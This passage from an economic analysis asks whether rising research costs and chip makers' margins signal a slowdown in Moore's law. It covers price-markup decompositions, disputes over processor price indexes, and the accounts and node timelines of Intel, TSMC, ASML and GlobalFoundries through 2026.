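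Rupp and Selberherr (2010) argued in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law* that a lack of money might soon slow the growth in transistor counts. They compared this limit with the one Moore had found in 1975, when chip designers were running out of "cleverness". With slower growth, transistor counts would take some years longer to reach the limits set by physics. For example, if physics allows six more doublings, the industry would reach that limit in 12 years at one doubling every two years, but in 18 years at one every three.

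Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* reported that Robert Colwell, who directed the microsystems office at the American defence research agency DARPA, similarly expected economics to matter as much as physics. It is difficult to test which limit comes first, because each further improvement costs more as transistors approach physical limits, and the same barrier may therefore be seen as either physical or financial.

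### Scoring the forecasts

The table scores each forecast on whether progress slowed, whether it slowed when the forecaster expected, and whether costs were the reason.

| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1995 | Wrong at first, since nodes came faster; right later | Far too early | Partly right: factory costs outgrew sales, but fewer firms shared the market |
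| Hutcheson, 2005 | Right: research growth slowed, and density growth later did too | He gave no date; Intel's longer cycle came about ten years later | Mostly wrong: research stayed near its usual share of revenue, and sales did not spiral down |
| Jelinek, 2009 | Wrong for density; partly right for cost per transistor | Wrong: mass production continued well past his limit | Wrong: customers paid enough to cover the machines |
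| Rupp and Selberherr, 2010 | Right | "Soon" is too vague to score strictly | Unclear, because physical limits were tightening too |

Correctly predicting that progress would slow shows little skill. No exponential lasts forever, as Moore put it in 2003, so anyone who predicts a slowdown without a date will eventually be right. The forecasts' timing was poor. The rule proposed earlier allows four years between a warning and a late node. Under that rule, Hutcheson's warning would count as a false alarm, and Moore's would even more clearly.

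All four also wrongly treated cost growth as fixed, when firms had ways to change it. They merged, shared suppliers' research, left the leading edge to others and found customers who would pay more. A spending-margin test with real margins would detect some of these changes, because higher prices raise the ceiling on research spending. It would still miss a slowdown in cost growth unless the analyst regularly updated the estimate.

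### Whether firms capped their research

The flat research share has two possible explanations. Hutcheson may have overestimated how much research was needed to keep density on schedule, and about 15% of revenue was enough. Or he may have been right, and firms held their spending down and let density fall behind.

Density growth did slow. In a chapter for the OECD, Kressel concludes that the historical pace of increase in transistor density is coming to an end. Rhines calculated in 2019 that revenue per transistor was still falling about 32% a year, but that figure measures price, which can fall without any gain in density. Memory chips, particularly flash, also dominate the figure, and he noted that buyers of processors saw slower declines. So the usual research share was probably not enough to sustain the old pace, unless physical limits would have slowed it at any level of spending.

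However, the shortfall was much smaller than Hutcheson's numbers imply. The equation Bloom and colleagues used assumes that progress is proportional to research. Under that assumption, if a two-year doubling had required 40% of revenue by 2020, firms spending 16% would have made only two-fifths of the progress, and density would have doubled every five years. If density instead doubled every three years, as Intel's longer cycle suggests, a two-year doubling would have required about 24% of revenue. The research needed would then have grown about 9% a year since 2004. This rough estimate relies on one company's announced pace, but it is close to the 10% annual growth, measured in dollars, in Bloom and colleagues' data.

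Nobody can tell from the research share alone whether firms could have afforded 24%, but the industry does not seem to have hit a hard ceiling near 15%. It spent nearly 18% in 2023 and about as much in 2024, and American firms spent 22%. Much of the new money went to firms that design chips. TechSpot reports that Nvidia raised its research budget by 47% in 2024, while TSMC, which only manufactures chips, raised its budget by 8.8%. Samsung, which does both, raised its budget by 71%. The industry as a whole could evidently pay for more research when it expected a good return, and for much of the 2010s it may not have expected one from faster scaling.

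The budget-share rule fits the industry totals best. Under the just-enough argument, the research share should have risen before density growth slowed, but it fell from 2012 to 2018. That argument could still hold for leading-edge firms, because their number dropped from about a dozen to three, which could hide a rising cost for each firm that remained.

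## What chip prices and competition reveal about margins

The spending-margin test treats a firm's margin as money available for research. But the margin also depends on how far above cost the firm can price its chips, which has more to do with rivals and demand than with how hard transistors are to shrink. A high margin does show that a firm can afford research, even if its profit comes from market power. However, a high or falling margin doesn't show whether the technology is improving or progress is getting harder.

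### Splitting a price into cost and markup

Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, separated market power from technology with an identity:

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × cost per transistor

The ratio of price to cost is the markup, which follows from the operating margin *m*:

markup = 1 ÷ (1 − *m*)

A firm with a 20% operating margin charges 1.25 times its costs, and one with a 30% margin charges 1.43 times. Suppose cost per transistor falls 30% in a year while the margin rises from 20% to 30%. The new price is 0.70 × 1.43 ÷ 1.25, or 80% of the old one. Someone who saw only prices would think costs had fallen 20%.

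Chips also improve in ways that the transistor count doesn't measure, so economists estimate how the price of a chip of constant quality changes. This price change roughly equals the change in markup plus the change in cost per transistor, minus any other improvement in quality.

Aizcorbe and colleagues applied this to Intel's processors and to the DRAM memory chips of Micron, the largest American maker. They measured cost as sales minus operating profit, so cost includes research. In their figures, a firm that raises its research budget without raising prices shows a higher cost and a lower markup, even if its factories have improved.

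| Chips and period | Constant-quality price, % a year | Due to markup | Due to cost per transistor | Other quality changes and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors, 1988–1994 | −30.0 | +2.8 | −32.1 | +0.2 |
| Intel processors, 1994–2001 | −63.1 | −5.3 | −34.7 | −25.0 |
| Intel processors, 2001–2004 | −40.5 | +11.2 | −25.5 | −23.4 |
| Micron DRAM, 1990–1995 | −14.9 | +14.5 | −24.6 | −1.2 |
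| Micron DRAM, 1995–2001 | −53.6 | −14.7 | −45.0 | −0.5 |
| Micron DRAM, 2001–2004 | −11.1 | +10.9 | −24.8 | +5.5 |

The parts do not add up exactly because changes in markup and cost also multiply each other.

Markups explain much of the movement in memory prices. DRAM makers built too many factories in the mid-1990s, and their margins collapsed. For Intel, the faster price declines after 1994 came mostly from improvements other than transistor count, such as fast on-chip memory, and from customers' greater willingness to pay for speed. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why are semiconductor prices falling so fast?*, similarly found that shrinking margins explained only about 3.5 percentage points of an average 24% decline in Intel's prices.

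Markups mattered more when Intel's price declines slowed after 2001. The rate of decline fell by 22.6 points, with the swing in markup contributing 16.5 points and cost contributing 9.2. But this split depends on the start date. Intel's margin was at its lowest in 2001, during the slump, so any period starting that year shows a large recovery. Starting in 2000 instead reduces the markup's contribution to 5 points and makes cost the main factor.

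Aizcorbe and colleagues then checked whether the slower fall in costs meant slower technical progress. They found that the two-year node cycle of the 1990s had continued until 2005. Intel also gave them its production cost per transistor for its most advanced high-volume chips, excluding research and overheads. That cost fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. They concluded that average cost fell more slowly after 2001 because the scale of production and the mix of chips sold had changed.

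In those years, margins rose and prices fell more slowly while the technology kept advancing at the same pace. The node dates are stronger evidence than the cost figure, because Intel later published data showing costs falling much more slowly in some of the same years.

### Did chip prices stop falling?

The same problem arises with the much larger slowdown in price declines after about 2010. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) found this slowdown in several kinds of chip, but *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argued that for processors it came mainly from a fault in the official index.

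| Product and measure | Earlier change a year | Later change a year |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, Korean export prices in dollars | −37.9% (2005–2011) | +2.3% (2011–2016) |
| Flash memory, Korean export prices in dollars | −26.9% (2005–2011) | −12.7% (2011–2016) |
| Foundry wafers, adjusted for quality | −16.1% (2005) | −8.1% (2010) |
| Intel desktop processors, Flamm's index | −36.9% (2006–2009) | −2.9% (2010–2014) |
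| Processors, official US producer price index | −37.7% (2005–2007) | −3.0% (2011–2015) |
| Processors, index of Byrne and colleagues | about −40% (2000–2008) | −42% (2009–2013) |

The memory figures need the same caution as the earlier ones, because by 2011 three firms made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM. Flat prices could therefore reflect weaker competition as well as slower progress. But Micron provides separate evidence of a technical limit. It told investors that scaling limits were slowing its growth in DRAM, and it stopped shrinking flash memory cells at 16 nanometres and began stacking them instead.

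The foundry figures come from a study by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels that ends in 2010. They show a slowdown, but they are too early to test the complaints of chip designers, who said foundry costs stopped falling only at the nodes introduced after 2012.

The dispute over processors concerns how to compare old chips with new ones. The official index used a matched-model method, which follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next. This works if a manufacturer cuts the price of old chips when better ones arrive. Suppose a firm sells a chip for $300, then releases one that runs 50% faster at the same price. The new chip costs a third less per unit of speed. If the firm cuts the old chip to $200, the matched price also falls by a third, but if it leaves the old chip at $300, the matched price does not change.

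According to *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Intel moved to the second practice in the mid-2000s. Byrne and colleagues think Intel then gave large customers unpublished discounts on older chips, so they used only the list prices of recently introduced models. They adjusted these prices for power use and for speed on standard test programs. The result is a hedonic index, which uses statistics to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature of a product.

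Flamm also built a hedonic index, but he used all of Intel's listed desktop models and a longer list of features, including the number of processor cores, clock speed and memory. He made several objections to the other study:

- Nobody outside Intel and its customers can observe the supposed discounts. Evidence from a European antitrust case suggests that large customers got heavy discounts even on new chips before 2006.
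- Intel did not stop changing its list prices. In 2008 and 2009, some new price lists changed 35% to 40% of the existing desktop prices.
- If hidden discounts on old chips had begun in 2006, retail prices should have started to fall relative to list prices as chips aged. Flamm compared the two for 163 models from 2000 to 2010 and found no such change.
- A speed score leaves out features that affect production cost. Two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Sawyer and So, added such features to a similar sample and found much slower price declines.

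The last objection is the most serious, because it changes the result without any assumption about discounts. Flamm later illustrated it with a simulated market in which the true price fell by $10, but an index that adjusted only for speed showed a fall of $75. The retail test is weaker, since only about 20% of Intel's processors were sold in retail boxes, and a discount negotiated with a large computer maker does not necessarily affect shop prices.

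Flamm's own performance data also suggest that a 42% annual decline in price per unit of performance is too fast. Intel's desktop processors improved by about 17% to 25% a year on the standard tests between 2005 and 2016. If performance rises 25% a year and chip prices stay the same, the price per unit of performance falls 20% a year. For it to fall 42%, the price of a new chip would also have to fall by more than a quarter every year, unless performance at a given price rose much faster than the average.

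But a change in markup alone cannot explain Flamm's 2.9% decline. If Intel's costs had still been falling 30% a year, as a two-year node cycle with steady wafer costs implies, its markup would have more than tripled between late 2010 and mid-2014. An operating margin of 30% would have become 79%, and Intel's margin did not rise nearly that far. Either its costs were falling much more slowly, or its list prices greatly understated the price declines that customers got, and probably both are partly true.

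Rising markups can explain only a limited slowdown in price declines. A rise in operating margin from 20% to 40% is very large for a chip maker, yet it raises the ratio of price to cost by only a third. Spread over three years, that slows price declines by about 10 percentage points a year, enough to hide steady technical progress, but over ten years the effect is only about 3 points a year. When price declines slow by 20 or 30 points and stay slow for a decade, the slowdown must mostly come from costs, quality or faulty measurement.

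### What happens without a rival

Intel's margins after 2010 are hard to interpret because its main rival had weakened. Flamm describes Intel's determined effort to raise profit margins from about that year, largely through higher average selling prices. The "greatly diminished" competitive threat from AMD helped. An analyst using the spending-margin test would have concluded that Intel could afford more research, although the next node had become no easier to develop.

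A weaker rival might also change how much research a firm wants to do. The just-enough argument suggests that Intel would do less, since it would lose fewer customers by being late. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, however, Goettler and Gordon (2011) used a model in which buyers look ahead when deciding whether to replace their computers, and innovation was higher with Intel as a monopolist than with Intel and AMD competing, as Pillai (2013) reports in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*.

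Even a monopolist has reason to improve its processors, because they last for years. It competes with the chips it has already sold and must offer something better to persuade their owners to upgrade. Without a rival to hold down prices, it can also keep more of what an improvement is worth to buyers, which makes improvement more profitable. Buyers therefore get faster chips but pay more for them.

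If Goettler and Gordon are right, a high margin that comes from weak competition can accompany more research. But their result concerns processor quality and does not show that a monopolist would shrink transistors faster. They also assume that the firm can turn research into better products, which is in doubt when a node is delayed.

Pillai points out that the history does not closely match their model, in which competition from AMD slows Intel's improvement. Intel's processors gained 50.2% a year in performance from 1990 to 2000, when AMD was catching up, and 22.9% a year from 2001 to 2008, when AMD fell behind again. This does not refute the model, since competition may have slowed Intel while something else had a larger effect.

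### Better machines or better designs

To find what else mattered, Pillai used processor performance instead of price, so that changes in margin could not be mistaken for technical progress. He collected data on 453 Intel processors released since 1971. In his model,

performance = constant × (number of transistors)^α ÷ transistor length

The exponent α measures how well a design turns extra transistors into performance. Shorter transistors improve performance in two ways: each one switches faster, and more of them fit on the chip. The number that fits grows with the square of the shrinkage, so performance grows (1 + 2α) times as fast as transistor length shrinks.

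Equipment makers determine how soon shorter transistors become available, while Intel's designers determine α. Pillai estimated both:

| Period | Performance growth a year | Average time between Intel's nodes | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 28.4% | 4.35 years | 0.53 |
| 1990–2000 | 50.2% | about 2 years | 0.78 |
| 2001–2008 | 22.9% | about 2 years | 0.14 |

On these estimates, better equipment caused most of the speed-up in the 1990s. It multiplied the growth rate by 2.13, compared with 1.24 for better design. Multiplied together, these factors imply a larger increase than the actual 1.79-fold. Pillai suggests that Intel may have adopted new equipment late in the first period, which would make the equipment makers' progress look slower than it was. After 2000, equipment improved at almost the same pace, and the fall in α alone halved the growth rate.

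Pillai describes that fall as a loss of efficiency at Intel, but the cause may be physics rather than Intel's designers. The model assumes that shorter transistors always run proportionally faster, which heat prevented from the early 2000s, so any lost speed appears as a lower α. If processors had gained nothing from faster switching after 2000, the same data would imply an α of 0.64, not far below the 0.78 of the 1990s. The division between equipment and everything else is more reliable, though it is based on only 13 intervals between nodes.

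The study also contains a warning sign that would not show up in margins. In the 1990s, a 30% reduction in transistor length went with a rise of about 41% in Intel's annual revenue. After 2001, the same reduction went with a rise of only about 10%, though this estimate is imprecise and the 2001 slump may have lowered it. If new nodes bring in less extra revenue, firms have less reason to pay for the next one. In Pillai's model, this can happen while margins stay steady, because the markup is constant.

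### Cost per transistor since 28 nanometres

Cost per transistor is a better technical measure than price because it leaves out the markup. In 2015 Intel published it for its own nodes, along with the processing cost and transistor area behind it, with the 130-nanometre node set to 1. Flamm read the numbers from its chart:

| Node | Year | Processing cost per unit area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
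|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

In earlier decades, chip makers held down processing cost per unit area by moving to larger silicon wafers, most recently at the 130-nanometre node. They expected to do so again at 22 nanometres, but the move never happened. Processing cost per unit area therefore kept rising, and cost per transistor fell only because transistor density rose faster.

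Intel's figures show no stall, but they are not consistent over time. In 2012 Intel told investors that its cost per transistor fell about 30% a year between 2001 and 2007 and about 18% a year afterwards. In 2015 it put the decline at 12% to 18% a year from 2001 to 2012, speeding up to 19% at 14 nanometres. Flamm thinks Intel switched from measuring the area transistors occupied on real chips to using a theoretical area that ignores some of the space needed for wiring. If so, the apparent improvement at 14 nanometres may be due more to the new definition than to better manufacturing.

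Firms that bought from foundries, or ran them, reported worse cost trends. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained that their manufacturing costs had stopped falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nanometres for five years. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising. Charts from those years showed the cost of a basic circuit rising at every node below 28 nanometres, though the assumptions behind them were seldom stated.

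Both accounts could be accurate, because fixed costs matter more at newer nodes. A set of masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometres and $10 million to $18 million at 14. The research firm Gartner put the cost of designing an advanced chip at $170 million at the 28-nanometre generation and $270 million at the 14-nanometre one. The following example uses $14 million for masks, Gartner's $270 million for design and $8,000 to process each wafer, within the range Flamm estimates for 14 nanometres:

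| Wafers made from one design | Masks per wafer | Design per wafer | Processing per wafer | Total per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2,800 | $54,000 | $8,000 | $64,800 |
| 100,000 | $140 | $2,700 | $8,000 | $10,840 |

The smaller customer pays six times as much per transistor for the same technology. Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014 from a few designs, so it could keep gaining from nodes that were no longer profitable for smaller firms. Flamm notes that many low-volume products stayed on older processes, where masks and design cost less.

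Both sides also had a reason to favour their own account, since Intel was defending its lead to investors and the foundries' customers wanted lower prices. Cost per transistor probably kept falling down to 14 nanometres for the largest producer, though more slowly than in the 1990s, and flattened or rose for many others.

The time between nodes matters as much as the cost saving at each one. In 2015 Intel expected cost per transistor to fall another 41% at its next node, 10 nanometres. Over two years, that would be a decline of 23% a year. But delays stretched the time between nodes to about five years, over which the same saving is only 10% a year. A firm can therefore report a normal improvement at each node while technical progress slows by more than half.

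### Which margin movements are technical signals

A fall in gross margin is a sign of technical trouble when a manufacturer's factories are busy, its selling prices are steady and its cost per transistor has stopped falling as planned. The sign is stronger if the margin stays low after the factory has had time to reduce defects, or if several firms have the same trouble at the same node. An analyst should check production costs directly, since a new process produces many defective chips and a new factory adds depreciation, both of which lower margins.

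A fall in margins during a slump or a memory price war is not evidence that technical progress is slowing. In the late 1990s, for example, DRAM margins shrank while new nodes arrived faster than before.

Rising margins are even less informative. They can come from cheaper transistors, but Intel's margins rose after 2010 when its rival was weaker, and Nvidia's and TSMC's current margins come during exceptional demand for AI chips. Such profits can pay for research as long as the firm keeps its market position. For the spending-margin test, an analyst should therefore calculate the ceiling on research spending twice, once with the current margin and once with the margin the firm earned when it last had a strong competitor.

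A steady margin can hide a technical problem. If cost per transistor stops falling and customers accept higher prices for denser chips, the manufacturer keeps its margin and its customers bear the cost. In that case, the signs of a slowdown are higher wafer prices and more customers staying on the older node.

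## What company accounts showed before firms slipped, quit or sped up

The spending-margin test requires the accounts of individual companies. Intel, TSMC and ASML have published theirs every year since 2010, a period in which Intel's manufacturing fell behind, TSMC took the lead, and ASML became the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines.

### Three firms' accounts since 2010

The 2026 figures below come from Intel's second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), and ASML's October forecast, as reported in 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). Earlier figures come from the companies' annual accounts. Intel reports in US dollars, TSMC in New Taiwan dollars and ASML in euros.

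| Firm and year | Revenue (billion) | Research (billion) | Research intensity | Capital spending ÷ revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 2010 | 43.6 | 6.6 | 15% | 12% | 65% | 36% |
| Intel 2012 | 53.3 | 10.1 | 19% | 21% | 62% | 27% |
| Intel 2015 | 55.4 | 12.1 | 22% | 13% | 63% | 25% |
| Intel 2018 | 70.8 | 13.5 | 19% | 21% | 62% | 33% |
| Intel 2020 | 77.9 | 13.6 | 17% | 18% | 56% | 30% |
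| Intel 2022 | 63.1 | 17.5 | 28% | 39% | 43% | 4% |
| Intel 2024 | 53.1 | 16.5 | 31% | 45% | 33% | −22% |
| Intel, first half of 2026 | 29.7 | 6.7 | 23% | 26% | 40% | −5% |
| TSMC 2010 | 420 | 30 | 7% | 45% | 49% | 38% |
| TSMC 2015 | 843 | 66 | 8% | 31% | 49% | 38% |
| TSMC 2020 | 1,339 | 109 | 8% | 38% | 53% | 42% |
| TSMC 2022 | 2,264 | 163 | 7% | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| TSMC 2024 | 2,894 | 204 | 7% | 33% | 56% | 46% |
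| TSMC 2025 | 3,809 | 246 | 6% | 33% | 60% | 51% |
| TSMC, first half of 2026 | 2,404 | 141 | 6% | about 35% | 67% | 59% |
| ASML 2010 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 3% | 43% | 28% |
| ASML 2012 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 12% | 4% | 42% | 25% |
| ASML 2015 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 17% | 6% | 46% | 25% |
| ASML 2020 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 16% | 7% | 49% | 29% |
| ASML 2024 | 28.3 | 4.3 | 15% | 7% | 51% | 32% |
| ASML 2026, forecast | 44–45 | – | – | – | about 56% | – |

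Samsung and Nvidia are missing because their figures are not comparable. Samsung's published research budget also covers phones, televisions and memory chips, and Nvidia owns no factories.

Intel's operating loss in the first half of 2026 includes $4.2 billion of restructuring and other charges. Without them, its operating margin would have been about 10%.

### Node dates and density gains

The density gains below are the companies' own claims. Each company chooses which kind of circuit to measure, so the figures are useful for following one firm over time but poor for comparing firms.

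| Node | Volume production | Density relative to an earlier node |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 28 nm | 2011 | |
| TSMC 20 nm | 2014 | 1.9× |
| TSMC 16 nm | 2015 | about the same |
| TSMC 10 nm | 2017 | 2× |
| TSMC 7 nm | 2018 | 1.6× |
| TSMC 5 nm | 2020 | 1.8× |
| TSMC 3 nm | 2022–23 | 1.6× for logic, 1.3× for a whole chip |
| TSMC 2 nm | late 2025 | 1.15× for a whole chip |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 (plan) | 1.2× for a whole chip |
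| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 2.5× |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 (plan: 2016) | 2.7× |
| Intel 4 | 2023 | 2× for logic |
| Intel 18A | start of 2026 | 1.3× over Intel 3, a refinement of Intel 4 |
| Intel 14A | 2028 (plan) | 1.3× |

TSMC's density rose about sixfold in the seven years between its 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre nodes, doubling every 2.7 years. From 7 to 3 nanometres, logic density rose 2.9-fold in about five years, doubling every 3.3 years.

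The density of a whole chip should rise by a factor of 1.15 × 1.2, or about 1.4, from 3 nanometres to A14. This will take roughly five years, a rate at which density doubles in about ten. Part of the apparent slowdown comes from measuring whole chips instead of logic alone, because whole chips also contain memory cells and analogue circuits, which shrink less. But whole-chip density rose only 1.3-fold from 5 to 3 nanometres, over about two and a half years, which is already a doubling time of six to seven years. The slowdown therefore began before the AI boom.

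TSMC's accounts showed no sign of the slowdown in its density gains. Its research intensity stayed at 7% or 8% from 2010 to 2024, and its gross margin rose. By the standard set out earlier, this counts against the spending-margin test, because density gains slowed while research intensity stayed flat and far below any plausible ceiling. Physical limits explain the slowdown better. Memory cells in the version of the 3-nanometre process that most customers use are no smaller than at 5 nanometres, though TSMC could clearly have paid for more research.

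TSMC also kept to its dates while promising less at each node. It describes A14 as delivering "full-node" improvements in performance, power and area, but A14 increases density by about a fifth, whereas a new node once doubled it. Analysts who count a firm as late only when it misses its own published plan will overlook this kind of slowdown.

### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

The industry's best-known recent delay was to Intel's 10-nanometre process. Intel planned it for 2016, but in July 2015 it postponed the first products to the second half of 2017. It shipped one processor model in small numbers in 2018 and began volume production in 2019.

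The rule proposed earlier gives a warning if a company's research intensity is rising and its operating margin is within three points of the required margin. For Intel in the years before the delay, the required margin is about 20%, the company's average for 2006–2008 and its lowest of the previous decade.

Intel's research spending rose from an average of 16.5% of revenue in 2010–2012 to 19.9% in 2012–2014. But its operating margin averaged 26% in the second period, six points above a level investors had tolerated before, and at Intel's size those six points were worth over $3 billion a year. The rule gives no warning in 2014, 2015 or 2016.

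A looser reading of the same accounts looks better for the test. Between 2010 and 2015, Intel's research grew 13% a year and its revenue 5%. Projecting those rates from 2015, with a ceiling of about 27%, gives

ln(27 ÷ 22) ÷ ln(1.13 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 2.8 years

In about 2018 an analyst could have predicted trouble at Intel, but the delay had already begun, and much of the increase in research spending had little to do with the node. Intel had bought the security-software firm McAfee and Infineon's wireless-chip business in 2011, and it was spending heavily to enter the phone market.

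Intel's accounts for 2015 to 2020, during the worst of the delay, are harder to reconcile with the test. Its research spending grew only about 2% a year while its revenue grew 7%, so its research intensity fell. Intel had the money for more research. Its operating margin reached 33% in 2018, and from 2018 to 2020 it spent about $38 billion buying back its own shares, nearly as much as the $40 billion it spent on research.

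Intel's managers probably did not think more research money would fix the process, or did not see how much a delay would eventually cost them. One could argue instead that investors wanted those buybacks, so the margin they required had gone up, but moving the ceiling afterwards would make the test impossible to fail.

The technical history supports the first of these. Intel had aimed for 2.7 times the density of its 14-nanometre node, more than a normal step, and extreme ultraviolet machines were not ready. So Intel had to print the finest features with older machines, in as many as five or six passes, and every pass added defects. Its managers later said they had set too aggressive a goal. American memory makers made a similar mistake around 1980 by attempting too many new techniques in one generation.

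TSMC took smaller steps than Intel. In 2015 it spent about $2 billion on research, a sixth of Intel's budget, and by 2018 it was producing chips in volume on a 7-nanometre process with a density close to that of Intel's 10-nanometre process. Intel's budget also covered processor design, so the gap in process research was smaller, but the comparison is still strong evidence that Intel's problem was its choice of technique rather than how much it spent.

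Intel's accounts deteriorated only after its new node was delayed. The rule first gives a warning on the results for 2022, seven years after Intel announced the delay. By then AMD, whose processors TSMC makes, had taken many of Intel's customers, and a slump in PC sales cut revenue further. Research spending as a share of revenue rose from 17% in 2020 to 31% in 2024, mostly because revenue fell by a third. The late node damaged Intel's finances, whereas the test is based on weak finances leading to a late node.

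### GlobalFoundries stops at 7 nanometres

GlobalFoundries fits the test much better. AMD created the company in 2009 by spinning off its factories, and Abu Dhabi's state investment fund came to own it. By 2014 GlobalFoundries had given up its own 14-nanometre process and licensed Samsung's. In August 2018 it stopped work on 7 nanometres, shortly before production was due to start, and AMD moved its 7-nanometre orders to TSMC.

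The prospectus for GlobalFoundries' 2021 stock-market listing shows that in 2018 the company had revenue of about $6 billion and spent about $0.9 billion on research, or about 15% of revenue. It also made a gross loss, meaning that its chips cost more to make than customers paid for them. Sales therefore left no money for research, and the company depended on its owner for all of its research funding.

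GlobalFoundries' underlying problem was its small size. TSMC spent about $2.8 billion on research in 2018, or 8% of its revenue. The same amount would have been 46% of GlobalFoundries' revenue. GlobalFoundries spent 15% of its revenue on research, but comparing that share with TSMC's 8% understates its disadvantage, because a smaller firm needs roughly the same process research as a larger one to reach the same node.

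GlobalFoundries said it stopped pursuing the newest nodes because fewer of its customers could afford to design chips for them, and its accounts match that explanation. Its research spending fell by about half in two years, to under $0.5 billion in 2020. By 2022 its gross margin was about 28%, partly because a worldwide chip shortage had raised prices.

The test worked here, but outsiders could not have used it at the time, because GlobalFoundries was private and published these figures only three years later. Its exit also did not slow density gains at the leading edge, because TSMC and Samsung both introduced 7-nanometre processes roughly on schedule. A firm's accounts may therefore be a more reliable sign that it will drop out than that Moore's law will slow, though the industry can absorb such exits only while several firms remain.

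### Chip makers pay for ASML's research

In 2012 the chip makers Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised their supplier ASML about €1.4 billion for research over five years, or about €280 million a year. The research was meant to speed up extreme ultraviolet lithography and machines for larger wafers. The three firms also bought 23% of ASML's shares for about €3.9 billion, but ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders rather than spending it on research.

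ASML's 2012 accounts did not show that it needed outside money for its next generation of machines. It spent 12% of its revenue on research that year and had an operating margin of 25%. Paying the extra €280 million a year itself would have reduced that margin to about 19%.

The agreement itself was more informative, because it showed that the three largest chip makers thought the machines might arrive too late for them, and that ASML's shareholders were unwilling to carry the whole risk of a technology with only a few possible buyers. The price was low for the chip makers. Intel promised about €830 million, or around 2% of its research budget each year, which was too little for an analyst to notice from Intel's research intensity alone.

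This is also one of the few cases where research money suddenly increased. ASML's research spending rose from €0.6 billion in 2012 to €1.1 billion in 2014. The chip makers' money could account for a little over half of the increase, and ASML's purchase of Cymer, which made the light sources for its machines, probably explains much of the rest. ASML evidently did not just use its customers' money to replace its own spending.

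Even with the money, Samsung and TSMC first used extreme ultraviolet machines for volume production only in 2018 and 2019, years later than ASML had hoped in 2012. For much of that time the light source was too weak to process wafers quickly enough. ASML suspended the work on larger wafers in 2013, and the industry never resumed it. Nobody can know how late extreme ultraviolet would have been without the money, but these dates suggest that some of the work had to be done in sequence, however much firms spent.

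Intel had contributed the most to the supplier's research but did not use the machines in volume until its Intel 4 process in 2023. This funding gave Intel no lead, since its competitors could buy the same machines.

### Intel's warning about 14A

In July 2025 Intel told its regulator that it "may pause or discontinue" its 14A process and later nodes unless it found a significant outside customer, according to CRN's *Intel’s Earnings Bombshell*. It also said it had found none for 18A. Intel wrote in the filing, as quoted by PC Gamer, that without such a customer 14A might not be "economical to develop and manufacture".

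According to Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* (2025), Intel's managers told investors that sales of its own processors could justify the investment in every node up to 18A but could not repay the capital needed for 14A. They were describing the cost of factories more than the cost of research.

Intel's accounts had shown clear warning signs. In the first half of 2025, its gross margin was 32.2%, and it spent 9.1% of revenue on sales and administration and 28.7% on research. Just to break even, it could have spent only about 23% of revenue on research.

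The cash version of the test gave a clearer and earlier warning. From 2022 to 2024 Intel spent about $75 billion on factories and equipment, while its operations generated about $35 billion in cash. It covered part of the gap by selling stakes in its factories. In 2024 the investment firm Apollo took a 49% stake in the company that runs Intel's newest Irish plant. Selling factory stakes to outside investors is probably a better sign of strain at a chip maker than any change in its research intensity.

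Intel has since withdrawn the threat, though it has not named a major outside customer for 14A. The US government bought about a tenth of the company in August 2025, and SoftBank and Nvidia bought smaller stakes. Demand for server processors then rose with the AI boom. In the first half of 2026 revenue was 16% higher than a year earlier, and gross margin rose to 39.9%. In the second quarter Intel committed to finish developing 14A, with several of its own future products designed for the node. It also bought back Apollo's stake for $14.2 billion.

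Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, reports that high-volume production on Intel's 14A process should begin in 2028. But Intel still ties the scale and pace of its factory building to the 14A orders it can secure from its own product groups and outside customers.

By October 2026 Intel had released version 0.9 of its 14A design kit, the files and rules customers need to design a chip for the process. It had also sold $23 billion of new shares. But *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) points out that Intel named no new outside customer for high-volume 14A production in its third-quarter results.

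Intel signed its first outside customer for the 18A family in November. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the deal without naming the customer (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). The customer will use 18A-P, a refined version of 18A (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Intel had started risk production of 18A-P, the trial stage before volume production, in June. The deal makes 14A easier to sell, but it does not meet the condition Intel set in 2025.

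Intel regained room in its finances for research partly by spending less on it. Its research spending in the first half of 2026 was 8% lower than a year before, even though it had committed to 14A. The savings came from job cuts and ending lower-priority projects. Total research spending can therefore fall while work on the next node holds steady or grows. The total that rose in 2010–2015 also included work unrelated to a new node.

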